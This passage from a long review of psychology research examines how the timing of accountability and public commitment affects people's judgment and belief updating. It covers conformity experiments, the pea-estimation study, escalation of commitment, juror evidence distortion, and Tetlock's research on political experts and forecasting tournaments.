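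The experiment involved 101 students at New York University. Some students sat face to face with three of the experimenters' accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and watched lights that supposedly showed the other participants' answers. Each student judged 18 sets of lines while looking at them and another 18 from memory. In each series the others unanimously gave a wrong answer 12 times, so a student could make at most 24 errors by following them.

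Before learning the others' answers, some students wrote their own on an unsigned sheet, which they later threw away. Others signed the sheet and knew that the experimenter would collect it. Another group, behind the partitions, used a "Magic Pad", on which writing disappears when one lifts the plastic cover. They erased each answer before going on to the next set of lines. The table gives the average number of times that students made an error by following the others.

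| How students first recorded their own answer | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Erasable pad | not tested | 3.90 |
| Unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

When students answered face to face, those who wrote on an unsigned sheet made 76% fewer errors than those who wrote nothing, and those who signed made 64% fewer, so signing added nothing. After seeing the results, Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students with unsigned sheets still felt that others could see what they had written. Students with pads could be sure that nobody would know what they had written, and they made only 34% fewer errors than those who wrote nothing. Even a fully private commitment therefore seems to have had some effect on answers, although private commitment had no clear effect on the complexity of people's thoughts in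 the 1989 experiment. Each group had only 11 to 13 students.

Commitment kept the students accurate here because their first answers were almost always right. People who judged Asch's lines alone made fewer than one error on average. No student ever started out wrong while the majority was right, so the experiment can't show whether writing an answer down helps people trust good evidence or makes them stick to whatever they wrote.

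Consistency could also reduce accuracy. Students who began with the memory series, where they could more easily doubt what they had seen, made an average of 5.71 errors over the two series, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard interpreted this to mean that students who had given in once found it easier to give in again. If so, committing to one's own judgment helps most when it happens before the pressure begins.

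Other students behind the partitions wrote nothing down but could win theater tickets if their group was among the five most accurate of twenty. They made 12.47 errors on average, more than twice as many as students in the same setup with no prize. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obliged to the others, although agreeing with wrong answers hurt the group's chances. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that groups should encourage members to state independent judgments, since a consensus is otherwise likely to be empty.

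An early commitment may also help when money could bias a judgment. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) studied people who could judge something before learning which judgment would pay them more. For example, a financial adviser who rates two funds before finding out which one pays a commission has an honest rating to stay consistent with.

### Neglecting helpful information

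Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, looked at what happens when the first judgment is poor and the new information is good. They showed 54 students in Bonn a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid them up to €10 for estimating the number accurately. Of these students, 28 wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter went round and recorded. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but didn't give an estimate yet.

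All the students then read that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615, and that such averages are often fairly close to the truth. They hadn't known this information was coming. Each student then gave a final estimate, the only one that affected their pay.

Of the students who had not yet given an estimate, 54% ended up within 300 peas of 2,615, compared with 28% of those who had. On average, the committed students finished 464 peas further from 2,615 and 512 peas further from the true number. The reported p-values imply that these differences were at least 0.65 standard deviations, but with so few students the true effects could be much smaller. One of the two tests of the first difference was also borderline (p just under 0.07). At the experiment's rates, the extra error cost the committed students a little under €2 on average.

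Simple arithmetic shows roughly how far they should have moved. Suppose that everybody's estimate is equally reliable and that people's errors are independent. The best combined estimate is then the plain average of all the estimates, including one's own. The students didn't know how large the earlier group was (it had 61 members), but even if they assumed only ten, someone who first guessed 4,000 should have moved to

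(4,000 + 10 × 2,615) / 11 ≈ 2,741

Many of the committed students moved much less than this, or not at all. Switching to 2,615 would have brought 23 of the 28 closer to the truth.

Unlike the 1989 experiment, this one has a right answer, new evidence and, for the committed students, estimates from before and after they saw the evidence. But none of the students expected to justify their estimates, so the experiment is about commitment alone. Having to defend the first estimate might have made the effect of commitment stronger or weaker.

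It is also unclear which part of committing mattered. Falk and Zimmermann assume that both groups formed a belief about the number of peas and that only one group had to state it. But someone who merely looks at a bowl may think "a few thousand" and get no more precise than that. Settling on a definite number may have done the harm, even if the experimenter never learned the number. Falk and Zimmermann do give a good reason to doubt that the committed students trusted their estimates more because they had worked harder on them. Harder work should have improved their final estimates, but those estimates were worse.

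Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, again found that writing down a first estimate made final beliefs less accurate. In 2011 they had emphasized the wish to impress others, but in 2018 they concluded that an internal desire to act consistently explains the results well.

Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 paper also describes an experiment on casual commitments. In a questionnaire, 32 students said how much of €15 they would give to charity if asked, and their answers averaged €4.27. When they later received €15 and could donate, they gave €5.38 on average, and about two-thirds gave exactly what they had said. Another 32 students, who had not answered the hypothetical question, gave an average of €7.63. This was a choice about money with no correct answer, but the result suggests that even a casual statement can influence what people do later.

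Their survey on punishment is harder to interpret. After reading about a horrible murder, 92% of one group of students approved of imprisoning the murderer for life without release. Only 68% approved in another group, which had first been asked whether even dangerous criminals deserve a second chance. Some of the second group may have wanted to be consistent with their first answer, but the question also reminded all of them of a reason for mercy. Any wish for consistency also had clear limits, since at least 11 of the 26 students who agreed that such criminals should be released went on to approve of never releasing this murderer.

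### Answering for a failing investment

There is a large literature on why people put more money into failing projects, a behavior psychologists call escalation of commitment. A few experiments in this literature vary whether and how people have to answer for the project.

Fox and Staw (1979), in *The Trapped Administrator*, had business students play managers whose earlier investment had gone badly. The students put more money into it when they were told that their jobs were insecure and that the company's directors had resisted the original policy. This fits the idea that people become more committed to a past decision when they must defend it. But the students had a reason to fear losing their jobs as well as to expect to explain themselves, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of accountability.

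Simonson and Staw (1992) compared two types of accountability among people who had already backed a losing product. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less additional money into it, while those who expected to be judged on the results tended to put in more. A plausible explanation is that a manager who abandons a product can still show that the reasoning was careful, but needs the product to recover for the results to look good. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite this experiment when they warn that outcome accountability can lead analysts to defend failed forecasts as "off on timing".

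Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate the result in 2021, keeping the materials and procedure as close to the original as possible, and found neither effect. They then ran a second experiment with more people and stronger accountability than in the original, and again accountability made no difference. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists only this replication and marks it as failed.

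The replication weakens the claim that, among people who have already backed a failing project, process accountability helps them cut their losses and outcome accountability makes them commit further. An organization with such a project should not expect a review of its decision process to get it to stop. The replication doesn't weaken Tetlock's finding about self-critical thinking before people take a stand, because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured how much people invested after a decision, not how they thought before one. Their result is also compatible with defensive bolstering, since people can think up more reasons for a decision without putting more money behind it, but it leaves less evidence that bolstering changes what people do.

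Staw made a related claim, based on a 1976 experiment, that people invest more in a failing project if they chose it themselves. The evidence for this is also mixed. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists that failure to find escalation alongside a replication with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers registered their plans in advance, partially supported Staw's claim.

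People who have backed a failing project also don't seem to avoid unwelcome information. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) gave people bad news about their own decisions and found no bias in the information they then looked for, contrary to a widely cited 1987 study. People who read both sides can still give too much credit to one of them.

### Leaning toward one side before deciding

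People can slant evidence before they have decided anything. The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes mock trials that Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, then at Cornell University, used to study this. They gave 126 students materials from a civil case and 122 students materials from a criminal one, and repeated the experiment with 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse. The students first watched an official video for jurors that warned against hasty conclusions. After each piece of evidence, participants marked which side it favored, which verdict they were leaning toward, and how confident they were that this verdict would win.

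Among the students, 75% slanted the evidence at least somewhat toward the side they favored at the time, as did 85% of the prospective jurors. Carlson and Russo call this pre-decisional distortion. The prospective jurors' distortion was about twice as large as the students', and people distorted the evidence more when they were more confident.

The percentages sound more dramatic than they are, because random variation alone would make about half of people's ratings tilt toward the side they favored. Even so, a small distortion can matter if it recurs. Suppose a juror starts with even odds and hears one witness whose testimony is twice as likely if the plaintiff is right. The odds are now 2 to 1 for the plaintiff. Two further witnesses each give testimony that is twice as likely if the defendant is right, so the odds should become

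2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

or 2 to 1 for the defendant. A juror who dismisses both of these witnesses as neutral, because the plaintiff seems to be winning, stays at 2 to 1 for the plaintiff. In effect the juror has used the first testimony several times, once as evidence and then again as a reason to discount what came later.

Distortion of this kind would produce a primacy effect like the one in Tetlock's 1983 trial study. Early notice of accountability removed that effect, and it may have done so by reducing distortion. But Tetlock compared final judgments, which don't show how people rated each piece of evidence as they read it.

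Carlson and Russo recommend delaying any overall judgment as long as possible. They also mention unpublished evidence that people who know about the bias can avoid it or at least greatly reduce it. A general warning is apparently not enough, since most of the students slanted the evidence soon after watching the video.

Their participants had to keep writing down which side they favored, which may have been a small commitment. So the trials don't quite show how much people distort evidence when they keep a leaning to themselves. Yaniv et al. (2012) provide some evidence about opinions that people merely hold. In three studies, they asked people to estimate uncertain quantities with the help of other people's opinions. Those who could first form their own estimate stuck to it and made too little use of the others' opinions. Those who couldn't form one first did better but were less confident.

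A committee member who says nothing at the first meeting may therefore still favor one option and spend the next week reading every memo in light of it. Silence may nevertheless help. In the pea experiment, students who had looked at the bowl without giving an estimate used the new information better than those who had given one.

### Why people might stick to a public stance

People may stick to a public stance because they want to look consistent to others, because they want to feel consistent, or because they have sound reasons for it. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) similarly distinguish between being consistent with one's self-image and being consistent with the image one wants others to have. These explanations often predict the same behavior, so experiments must vary the audience or the evidence to tell them apart.

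The clearest evidence that people want to look consistent comes from another of Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 experiments. They showed students two texts for a minute each and asked how many times the letter "e" appeared in each. Everybody knew the number was the same in both. In one condition, each of 32 "principals" then chose one of two students to make a third estimate, and both the principal and the chosen student could earn money from it. The principals knew only how far apart each student's two estimates had been. In the other condition, 72 students made the two estimates without a principal.

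Seventy-five percent of the principals chose the student whose estimates were closer together. The students seem to have anticipated this, since their two estimates differed by an average of 17.3 when a principal would choose between students and 53.8 when there was no principal. Among students with no principal, those with more consistent estimates tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.43 between inconsistency and error). With a principal, consistency was no longer a reliable sign of accuracy, because less able students also gave consistent answers. Falk and Zimmermann (2017) conclude in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* that people act consistently because others value consistency as a sign of skill.

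Giving similar estimates was not necessarily a mistake, since the students knew that the right answers were identical. The experiment shows that an audience can make people more consistent, but not that this made their estimates worse.

Falk and Zimmermann also built a mathematical model of when the wish to look able outweighs the wish to be right. In the model, able people always know the right answer, and everyone else has to rely on imperfect evidence. Someone in the less able group has publicly chosen one of two answers and then sees evidence for the other. Let *l* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the first answer is right. Keeping it gives a chance *l* of being right, and switching gives a chance 1 − *l*, so switching improves the chances by 1 − 2*l*. But only less able people ever have a reason to switch, so switching gives them away. If they keep their first answer,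 the audience still thinks they are able with probability α, the share of able people. They therefore keep it whenever

α × β ≥ 1 − 2*l*

where β is how much they value being thought able, compared with a value of 1 for being right.

Suppose the early evidence was 60% reliable and pointed to the first answer, while the later evidence is 75% reliable and points to the second. The odds that the first answer is right are then 6/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, so *l*, the probability that it is right, is one third. Switching would raise the chance of being right from one third to two thirds. If half of all people are able, someone who values being thought able at least two thirds as much as being right will still keep the first answer, even though it is probably wrong.

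In the model, the right answer stays the same. Falk and Zimmermann point out that when circumstances have clearly changed, an audience may see a refusal to change one's mind as rigidity. This gives people who do change their minds, such as politicians, a reason to explain at length what has changed.

A wish to feel consistent should affect people even when nobody is watching. Deutsch and Gerard's students with erasable pads had no audience for what they had written, but they still resisted group pressure better than students who had written nothing. That fits a private wish for consistency, but Deutsch and Gerard also note that the pad kept students from misremembering what they had first seen, so some of them may just have had a better record of the evidence. Falk and Zimmermann add that people may stick to an answer to avoid the effort of thinking again.

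Deutsch and Gerard's students also had a good reason to keep their answers, because they could see the lines. Good reasons explain much less of why students in the pea experiment kept their estimates, since most of the committed students would have done better by moving to the earlier group's average. Some may have believed that their own estimate was good, but that belief was usually wrong.

Outside such experiments, a person who keeps a stance because the criticism is weak can look just like one who keeps it out of pride. It helps to see whether strong evidence moves the person more than weak evidence, as it should if their reasons are sound. It also helps to ask people who have seen the same evidence but never took a public stance. If they find the stance much less convincing, the person who took it may be protecting a reputation or self-image, or may know something they don't.

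## Reviews, replications and tests outside the laboratory

By the late 1990s, researchers had found that accountability could make people more careful, leave their judgment unchanged or make their mistakes worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research to explain why the effects differed. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reach a judgment than in a particular outcome, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

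### When the conditions fail

According to Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, people often conform when they know the audience's views, and often defensively bolster their position when they learn only after acting that they are accountable. In the trial and personality experiments, where people had not yet given an answer, late notice merely failed to help.

The other conditions make sense for similar reasons. Someone who answers to a donor who wants reassurance will think about how to reassure the donor, whether or not the project is working. A manager whose audience cares only about results may keep a failing project going in the hope that it recovers, although an attempt to replicate the main experiment on this failed. An audience that knows little about the subject will accept a plausible story, so people don't need to prepare for objections that only an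 expert would raise. People who think nobody has a right to question them may resent the demand and give it as little thought as they can.

Accountability that meets the conditions makes self-critical thinking more likely but doesn't guarantee better judgment, as Tetlock and Boettger's results with useless facts show. A juror who thinks harder may make fewer careless mistakes but won't learn how to combine probabilities that way. In Lerner's later framework (2003), accountability can reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse.

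### Five decades of experiments

For their review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) searched for English-language work that mentioned both "accountability" and "experiment". They included 211 studies from 1970 to 2016, which reported 266 experiments. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions and behavior, but warn that such results do not always apply directly to public administration.

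Aleksovska and colleagues scored each test of an effect 1 if accountability increased the outcome, −1 if it reduced it and 0 if it had no effect, then averaged the scores. Two positive results and one null result give (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. The average measures how consistently the effects go in one direction, but not how large they are. A test with 40 people also counts as much as one with 400. A meta-analysis would combine the sizes of the effects and give more weight to the more precise studies.

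Aleksovska and colleagues also analysed the timing of accountability separately. They present the results in a diagram whose arrows show positive effects, negative effects and no effect. To keep the diagram readable, they removed every outcome for which no experiment had found an effect. It therefore does not reliably show how often researchers have looked for a timing effect without finding one.

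At least three of the 211 studies compare people who became accountable, or took a stand, at different points: Tetlock's murder trial experiment, Tetlock and Kim's personality experiment and the 1989 experiment on policy issues. The best-known evidence on timing therefore comes from one research group, but Tetlock wrote or co-wrote only 13 of the 211 studies, so the wider literature doesn't depend on that group.

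The search terms also missed relevant research, including the pea experiment and Deutsch and Gerard's experiment on group pressure, presumably because these studies are about commitment and their authors didn't describe them in terms of accountability. The review therefore covers the effects of having to justify oneself much better than the effects of merely putting an answer on record.

A brief search found no meta-analysis of the timing effect and no direct replication of any of the three timing experiments. Such studies may exist, but the size of the effect remains uncertain until one is found.

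### A murder trial becomes a bankruptcy

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) is the study closest to a replication. It turned Tetlock's murder trial into a case about a bankrupt semipublic organization whose chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Participants read nine facts that suggested guilt and nine that suggested innocence, in varying orders, then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and gave their reasons from memory.

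The first two samples were 86 students and 77 professional regulators. Telling some of them that others would assess their judgments had no effect, and discussions afterwards suggested that participants had sometimes missed or disregarded the message. The researchers then recruited 85 judges and other legal professionals, and told some of them that they would have to account for their judgments face to face to peers and professors at the same workshop. These participants remembered more facts correctly and made fewer errors than the others. If the two groups were about equal in size, the reported statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations in facts remembered and 0.5 in errors.

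The better recall matches one of Tetlock's original results, and seeing it in professionals is useful. But the researchers strengthened the message and changed the type of participant at the same time, so we can't tell which change made the difference. They also tested several outcomes, which raises the chance that one would look significant by luck. The usual correction for three outcomes requires a p-value below about 0.017. The recall result meets that standard (p = 0.008), but the error result doesn't (p = 0.027).

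Accountability did not change how the legal professionals reasoned, as judged by whether they listed separate points or weighed the evidence for and against in a connected argument. This measure is cruder than integrative complexity, but it is the closest the study came to measuring self-critical thinking.

The study also can't confirm that accountability removes the primacy effect, because its participants didn't show one. Students and regulators instead gave too much weight to what they had read last. They answered immediately, when the latest facts were still fresh, whereas Tetlock's participants spent two minutes thinking about the evidence before they had to recall it. According to the abstract, accountability prevented this recency effect, but the results section gives no figures to support that. Every accountable participant knew they would be accountable before reading the evidence,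 so the study tests whether accountability helps but not whether it has to come early.

### Justifying judgments about toxic bugs

Two experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017), are a counterexample to Tetlock's statement to Beck that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions", for better or worse. Participants looked at pictures of imaginary bugs and estimated how toxic they were from features such as leg length and the number of spots on their backs. They made 250 estimates during training and learned the right answer after each one. People in the justification group knew from the start that they would sometimes have to explain an estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it, but they did not know when. They had to do this on 20 randomly chosen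 trials, just after giving the estimate.

In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features combined in a complicated way. People could do well by remembering similar bugs, and Hoffmann and colleagues expected that having to give reasons would get in the way. In the second, with 110 people, each feature added a fixed amount to the toxicity, so they expected that giving reasons would help. Neither prediction came true. When participants in the second experiment later judged new bugs on a scale from 0 to 50, the typical error was 6.2 points for people who had given reasons and 5.8 for those who hadn't. The data were about 11 times as likely if giving reasons made no difference as if it improved accuracy.

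Justifying their judgments did make people slightly less confident, but only on the trials where they had just given a justification. The quality of their explanations was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their judgments. Many people mentioned superficial features, and Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that participants may not have understood their own method well enough to improve it.

These results limit the claim that accountability improves judgment, but they are less informative about self-criticism on contested questions. The participants had no opinion to defend and no objections to anticipate, and they already learned from frequent feedback when they were wrong. They could also earn money for accuracy, which gave everyone a reason to be careful. Hoffmann and colleagues add that written explanations for a stranger may put less pressure on people than an interview.

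They also suggest a different reading of earlier research. Many experiments that seem to show the benefits of process accountability compare it with outcome accountability. If outcome accountability makes people perform worse, process accountability will look helpful even if it does nothing. An experiment needs a third group that is not accountable at all to tell these explanations apart.

The experiments in Sluga's dissertation also focus on process and outcome accountability. They cover learning from several cues, solving puzzles that need sudden insight, choosing a decision strategy that suits the situation, and lending decisions by loan officers. They concern what reviewers should evaluate, but not whether people should learn about the review before or after they take a stand.

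### How strong each half of the finding is

There is moderately good evidence that people who expect to face an audience with unknown views think more self-critically before taking a stand. Experiments in 1983 and 1989 support this directly, and the trial and personality experiments suggest that early notice matters. Ploger's null result and the unchanged reasoning style of the legal professionals count against it. The effect is probably real in some settings, but I expect it to be smaller and less reliable than it was in 1989.

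There is less evidence that people bolster a stand once they have taken it. It comes mainly from the fall in complexity in the 1989 experiment, since the measure of one-sidedness gave only weak support and the experiments on failing investments measured spending rather than thinking. Reviews such as Hall and colleagues' repeat the claim about bolstering, but they can't add evidence beyond the original experiments. The pea experiment is better evidence that people stick to an answer they have already given, but it tested commitment without accountability.

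### Advertising staff and their constituencies

A study of professionals at advertising agencies is closer to a test of updating. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) asked staff from several agencies for their private judgments of 12 advertisements. The staff then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. Some expected to have to justify their predictions. Brown could use the earlier judgments to estimate how much weight staff gave to their own opinions and to the research.

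Accountability led account managers and research staff to give more weight to the research, but it led creative staff to give it less. Brown thinks this is because each group had a different audience in mind. Supervisors in account service and research tend to favor numbers, while people in creative departments value empathy and personal judgment. Brown calls this "policy bolstering", since people defended their own department's way of making decisions.

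Whether accountability made these professionals more responsive to new evidence therefore depended on whom they felt they had to answer to. If a committee includes people from both kinds of department, making each of them accountable may push their views further apart. Accountable staff were also more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate, which is the opposite of what Hoffmann and colleagues found. So more confidence after a review is not a sign that the review worked.

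More encouragingly, accountable staff relied more on their own judgment when the research was a poor guide to what consumers would like. By contrast, Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students let useless facts influence them more. Perhaps the professionals knew enough about consumer research to recognize when it was weak.

### From individuals to organizations

Most accountability research is done in settings very different from an organization deciding on its public position. According to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, which cites the 2019 review, 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used students. The effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals. Students may be more eager to do what an experimenter seems to want, and professionals may have less room to improve. In the bankruptcy case, almost half of the regulators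 recalled facts without a mistake, compared with 8% of the students.

The literature on workplaces is growing, and Hall and colleagues found 57 empirical articles set in organizations and published since 1998. They emphasize that accountability affects people through what they perceive, so a formal rule may have little effect if staff don't notice it or don't take it seriously. The students and regulators in the bankruptcy experiment show how easily this happens. A sentence in a staff handbook saying that somebody may review a decision could be just as easy to miss.

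Hall and colleagues also describe Frink and Klimoski's 1998 objection that researchers had concentrated too much on single events. In a typical experiment, a student explains one judgment to a stranger. An employee answers to the same manager for years and usually knows what the manager thinks, so the condition that the audience's views be unknown is hard to meet inside an organization. It may be easier to meet with an outside reviewer if the staff have not read the reviewer's earlier reports.

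An organization also divides tasks that a participant in an experiment does alone. One person may do the analysis, another may approve the position and a third may defend it in public. The analyst might think self-critically about objections that the person in charge never hears. On the other hand, a new director can drop a predecessor's position without admitting to a personal mistake. The 1989 experiment tested people one at a time, but the 2019 review lists experiments on groups, including work by Kroon and colleagues that compares individual with collective accountability.

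Formal rules can make it easier or harder to revise a view. Tetlock and Mellers quote standards for US intelligence analysts from 2007, one of which says that analysis should be consistent over time or else point out changes and explain the reasons for them. This is better than simply expecting consistency, because it explicitly allows analysts to change their minds. But only analysts who revise an estimate have to explain themselves. Analysts who repeat last year's estimate despite important new evidence should arguably have to explain that too.

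Field experiments could settle some of these questions, and a few exist. The 2019 review lists one on monitoring corruption in Indonesia and another on police body cameras in Mesa, Arizona, both mainly about how people behave when others can check on them. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), published in *Psychological Science* in July, reports preregistered analyses of the gap between the ratings that employees of different races receive. It describes itself as the first field experiment on whether accountability reduces workplace discrimination, although accountability is a common recommendation. A smaller gap would matter a great deal to those employees, but managers could produce one by changing the ratings without changing their opinions.

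Tetlock and Mellers recommend that intelligence agencies test new accountability systems in controlled field trials, introduced in phases. A research organization could run a modest version by telling a random half of its authors at the outset that an outside expert will question them about their report, and telling the other half only once they have a draft. All authors could privately record a probability for their main claim, read the same new evidence and give a second probability. If the authors told early revised their estimates by amounts closer to what the evidence warranted, that would be direct evidence that early notice improves updating. An organization that publishes ten reports a year would have only five in each group, so it would probably need to pool its results with those of other organizations to learn anything useful.

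## Forecasting tournaments and the long study of political experts

Two large research projects followed people who recorded forecasts and later learned what had happened. In a study that Tetlock began in the 1980s, political experts usually changed their views by less than their own earlier answers required. Volunteers in the forecasting tournaments of the 2010s came closer to revising by the right amount, and those who revised frequently tended to be more accurate. So people don't always cling to a forecast after recording it, but the two groups differed in many ways that could explain the contrast.

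### How far experts moved when they were wrong

Tetlock began the study after watching political advisers explain away their mistakes about the Soviet Union. According to the summary of his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007), liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither side seemed to learn much from Mikhail Gorbachev's rise. Vague claims are easy to reinterpret afterwards, so Tetlock asked experts for numerical forecasts.

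About 280 experts took part, all anonymous volunteers, according to a 2011 Cato Unbound essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the 2005 book in which Tetlock reported the results. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position at the next election.

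To find out how experts changed their minds, Tetlock also asked how confident they were in their understanding of a country's politics. They estimated how likely each outcome was if that understanding was right and if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he asked again how confident they were. The experts' earlier answers therefore determined how much their confidence should change.

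Suppose that in 1988 an expert is 80% confident that the Soviet Communist Party is too entrenched to allow radical reform. The expert gives reform a 20% chance if this view is right and a 60% chance if the rival view is right. If reform comes, the odds on the expert's view should become

80/20 × 20/60 = 4/3

or about 57%, a fall of 23 percentage points.

Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. He took the names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. When their forecasts were wrong, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 19% of the required amount and foxes by 59%, according to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book. In the Soviet example, a hedgehog's confidence would fall from 80% to about 76%, and a fox's to about 67%.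 Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

When their forecasts were right, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required amount and foxes 60%. Foxes were about equally slow in both directions, while hedgehogs were slow mainly when they had been wrong. This imbalance does more harm than slowness alone. In the Soviet example, the expert's confidence should rise by 9 points, to 89%, if reform fails. A hedgehog would gain 7 points if reform fails but lose only 4 if it succeeds. Even if the rival view is correct and reform has a 60% chance, the hedgehog loses no confidence on average, while an expert who followed Bayes' rule would lose about 10 points.

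Experts had many surprises to learn from. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events the experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, so these forecasts were wrong about three times as often as the experts expected.

### "It almost happened"

LeCompte lists seven defenses that experts used after a wrong forecast. Some said the predicted outcome had almost happened, or would still happen later. Others blamed an outside shock, bad luck or a flawed test. Experts also argued that politics is too unpredictable for one result to mean much, or that they had made "the right mistake" because the opposite error would have been more dangerous. Hedgehogs relied on these defenses more than foxes did.

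Any of these defenses can be correct. Someone who had predicted that hardliners would retake control in Moscow could reasonably point to the coup attempt of August 1991. If the coup nearly succeeded, its failure is weaker evidence against the prediction than the outcome alone suggests. Experts may have learned more than the outcome, so the share of the required change that they made is an imperfect measure of stubbornness.

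However, people who sincerely believe that near misses should count would also count them for their rivals. Collins reports that experts commonly called their own errors near misses, but almost none excused other people's failed predictions on the same grounds. When Tetlock gave forecasters partial credit for near misses, hedgehogs caught up with foxes only if the credit was implausibly large.

Experts' faulty memories also made it harder for them to learn. Many recalled giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. An expert who gave an outcome 30% but remembers giving it 60% has little reason to feel surprised by it. A written forecast can correct that memory, but it can't show whether an excuse for a wrong forecast is fair.

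Foxes' readiness to take new possibilities seriously could make their judgment worse, much as useless facts had swayed Tetlock and Boettger's students. When Quebec was considering leaving Canada, Tetlock asked some experts to assign probabilities to detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and the foxes' totals averaged 2.09. Even after the foxes adjusted their answers to add up to 1, the exercise left their forecasts about as inaccurate as the hedgehogs'.

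### Ten months of accountability

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a competition between research teams to predict world events. Tetlock helped run the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Welton Chang and colleagues used the competition's fourth year for an experiment on accountability, which they published in 2017. Over ten months, 1,850 forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could revise their probabilities at any time until a question closed.

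All the accountable forecasters took a 90-minute course on forecasting, and Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of three systems. Under outcome accountability, a forecaster's score depended only on accuracy. Under process accountability, half the score came from other forecasters' ratings of the person's written reasons, and half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, including how often the person revised forecasts. A hybrid system gave accuracy and process equal weight.

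The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is

(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08

If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.28. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table gives the scores for each group's average forecast.

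| What forecasters had to answer for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (outcome accountability) | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process (hybrid) | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.41 |

The last score is weaker evidence for accountability than it looks, because Chang and colleagues did not randomly assign forecasters to that group from the same pool as the others. They recruited its members through press coverage, set fewer entry requirements and put the group on a separate website. This difference in recruitment might explain the gap. The group's lack of training probably doesn't, since untrained forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy did about as well as trained ones (0.27 against 0.28). Chang and colleagues' account is slightly confusing, because they mention a random draw on the separate website but still warn that assignment to this group was not random.

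The comparison between the other groups is much stronger, and it goes against the usual advice to judge people on process. Individual forecasters judged on process did modestly worse than those judged on accuracy, by about 0.02, and the difference was not significant on another measure of accuracy. The two groups did about equally well on questions that opened early in the season, but those judged on accuracy did better on later questions. They may have learned more from their results, which they received whenever a question was settled. Chang and colleagues tried only one version of each system, so better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group.

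Process accountability made people more persuasive. Forecasters who read other people's reasons changed their own predictions 10.6% of the time when the writer was under process accountability, 9.9% under the hybrid system and 8.2% under outcome accountability. About 85% of those changes improved accuracy, whichever system the writer was under. Having to explain one's reasoning well may therefore help colleagues revise their forecasts, even if it does little to improve one's own.

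All the accountable forecasters knew from the start what they would have to answer for, so the experiment can't show whether early notice matters. It also measured accuracy, which depends on both people's first forecasts and how they revise them.

### How accurate forecasters revise

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied forecast revisions directly, using data from all four years of the competition. They focused on 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They measured how people revised on a random half of the questions and used this to predict their accuracy on the other half, so that they did not judge revision habits by the same forecasts used to measure them.

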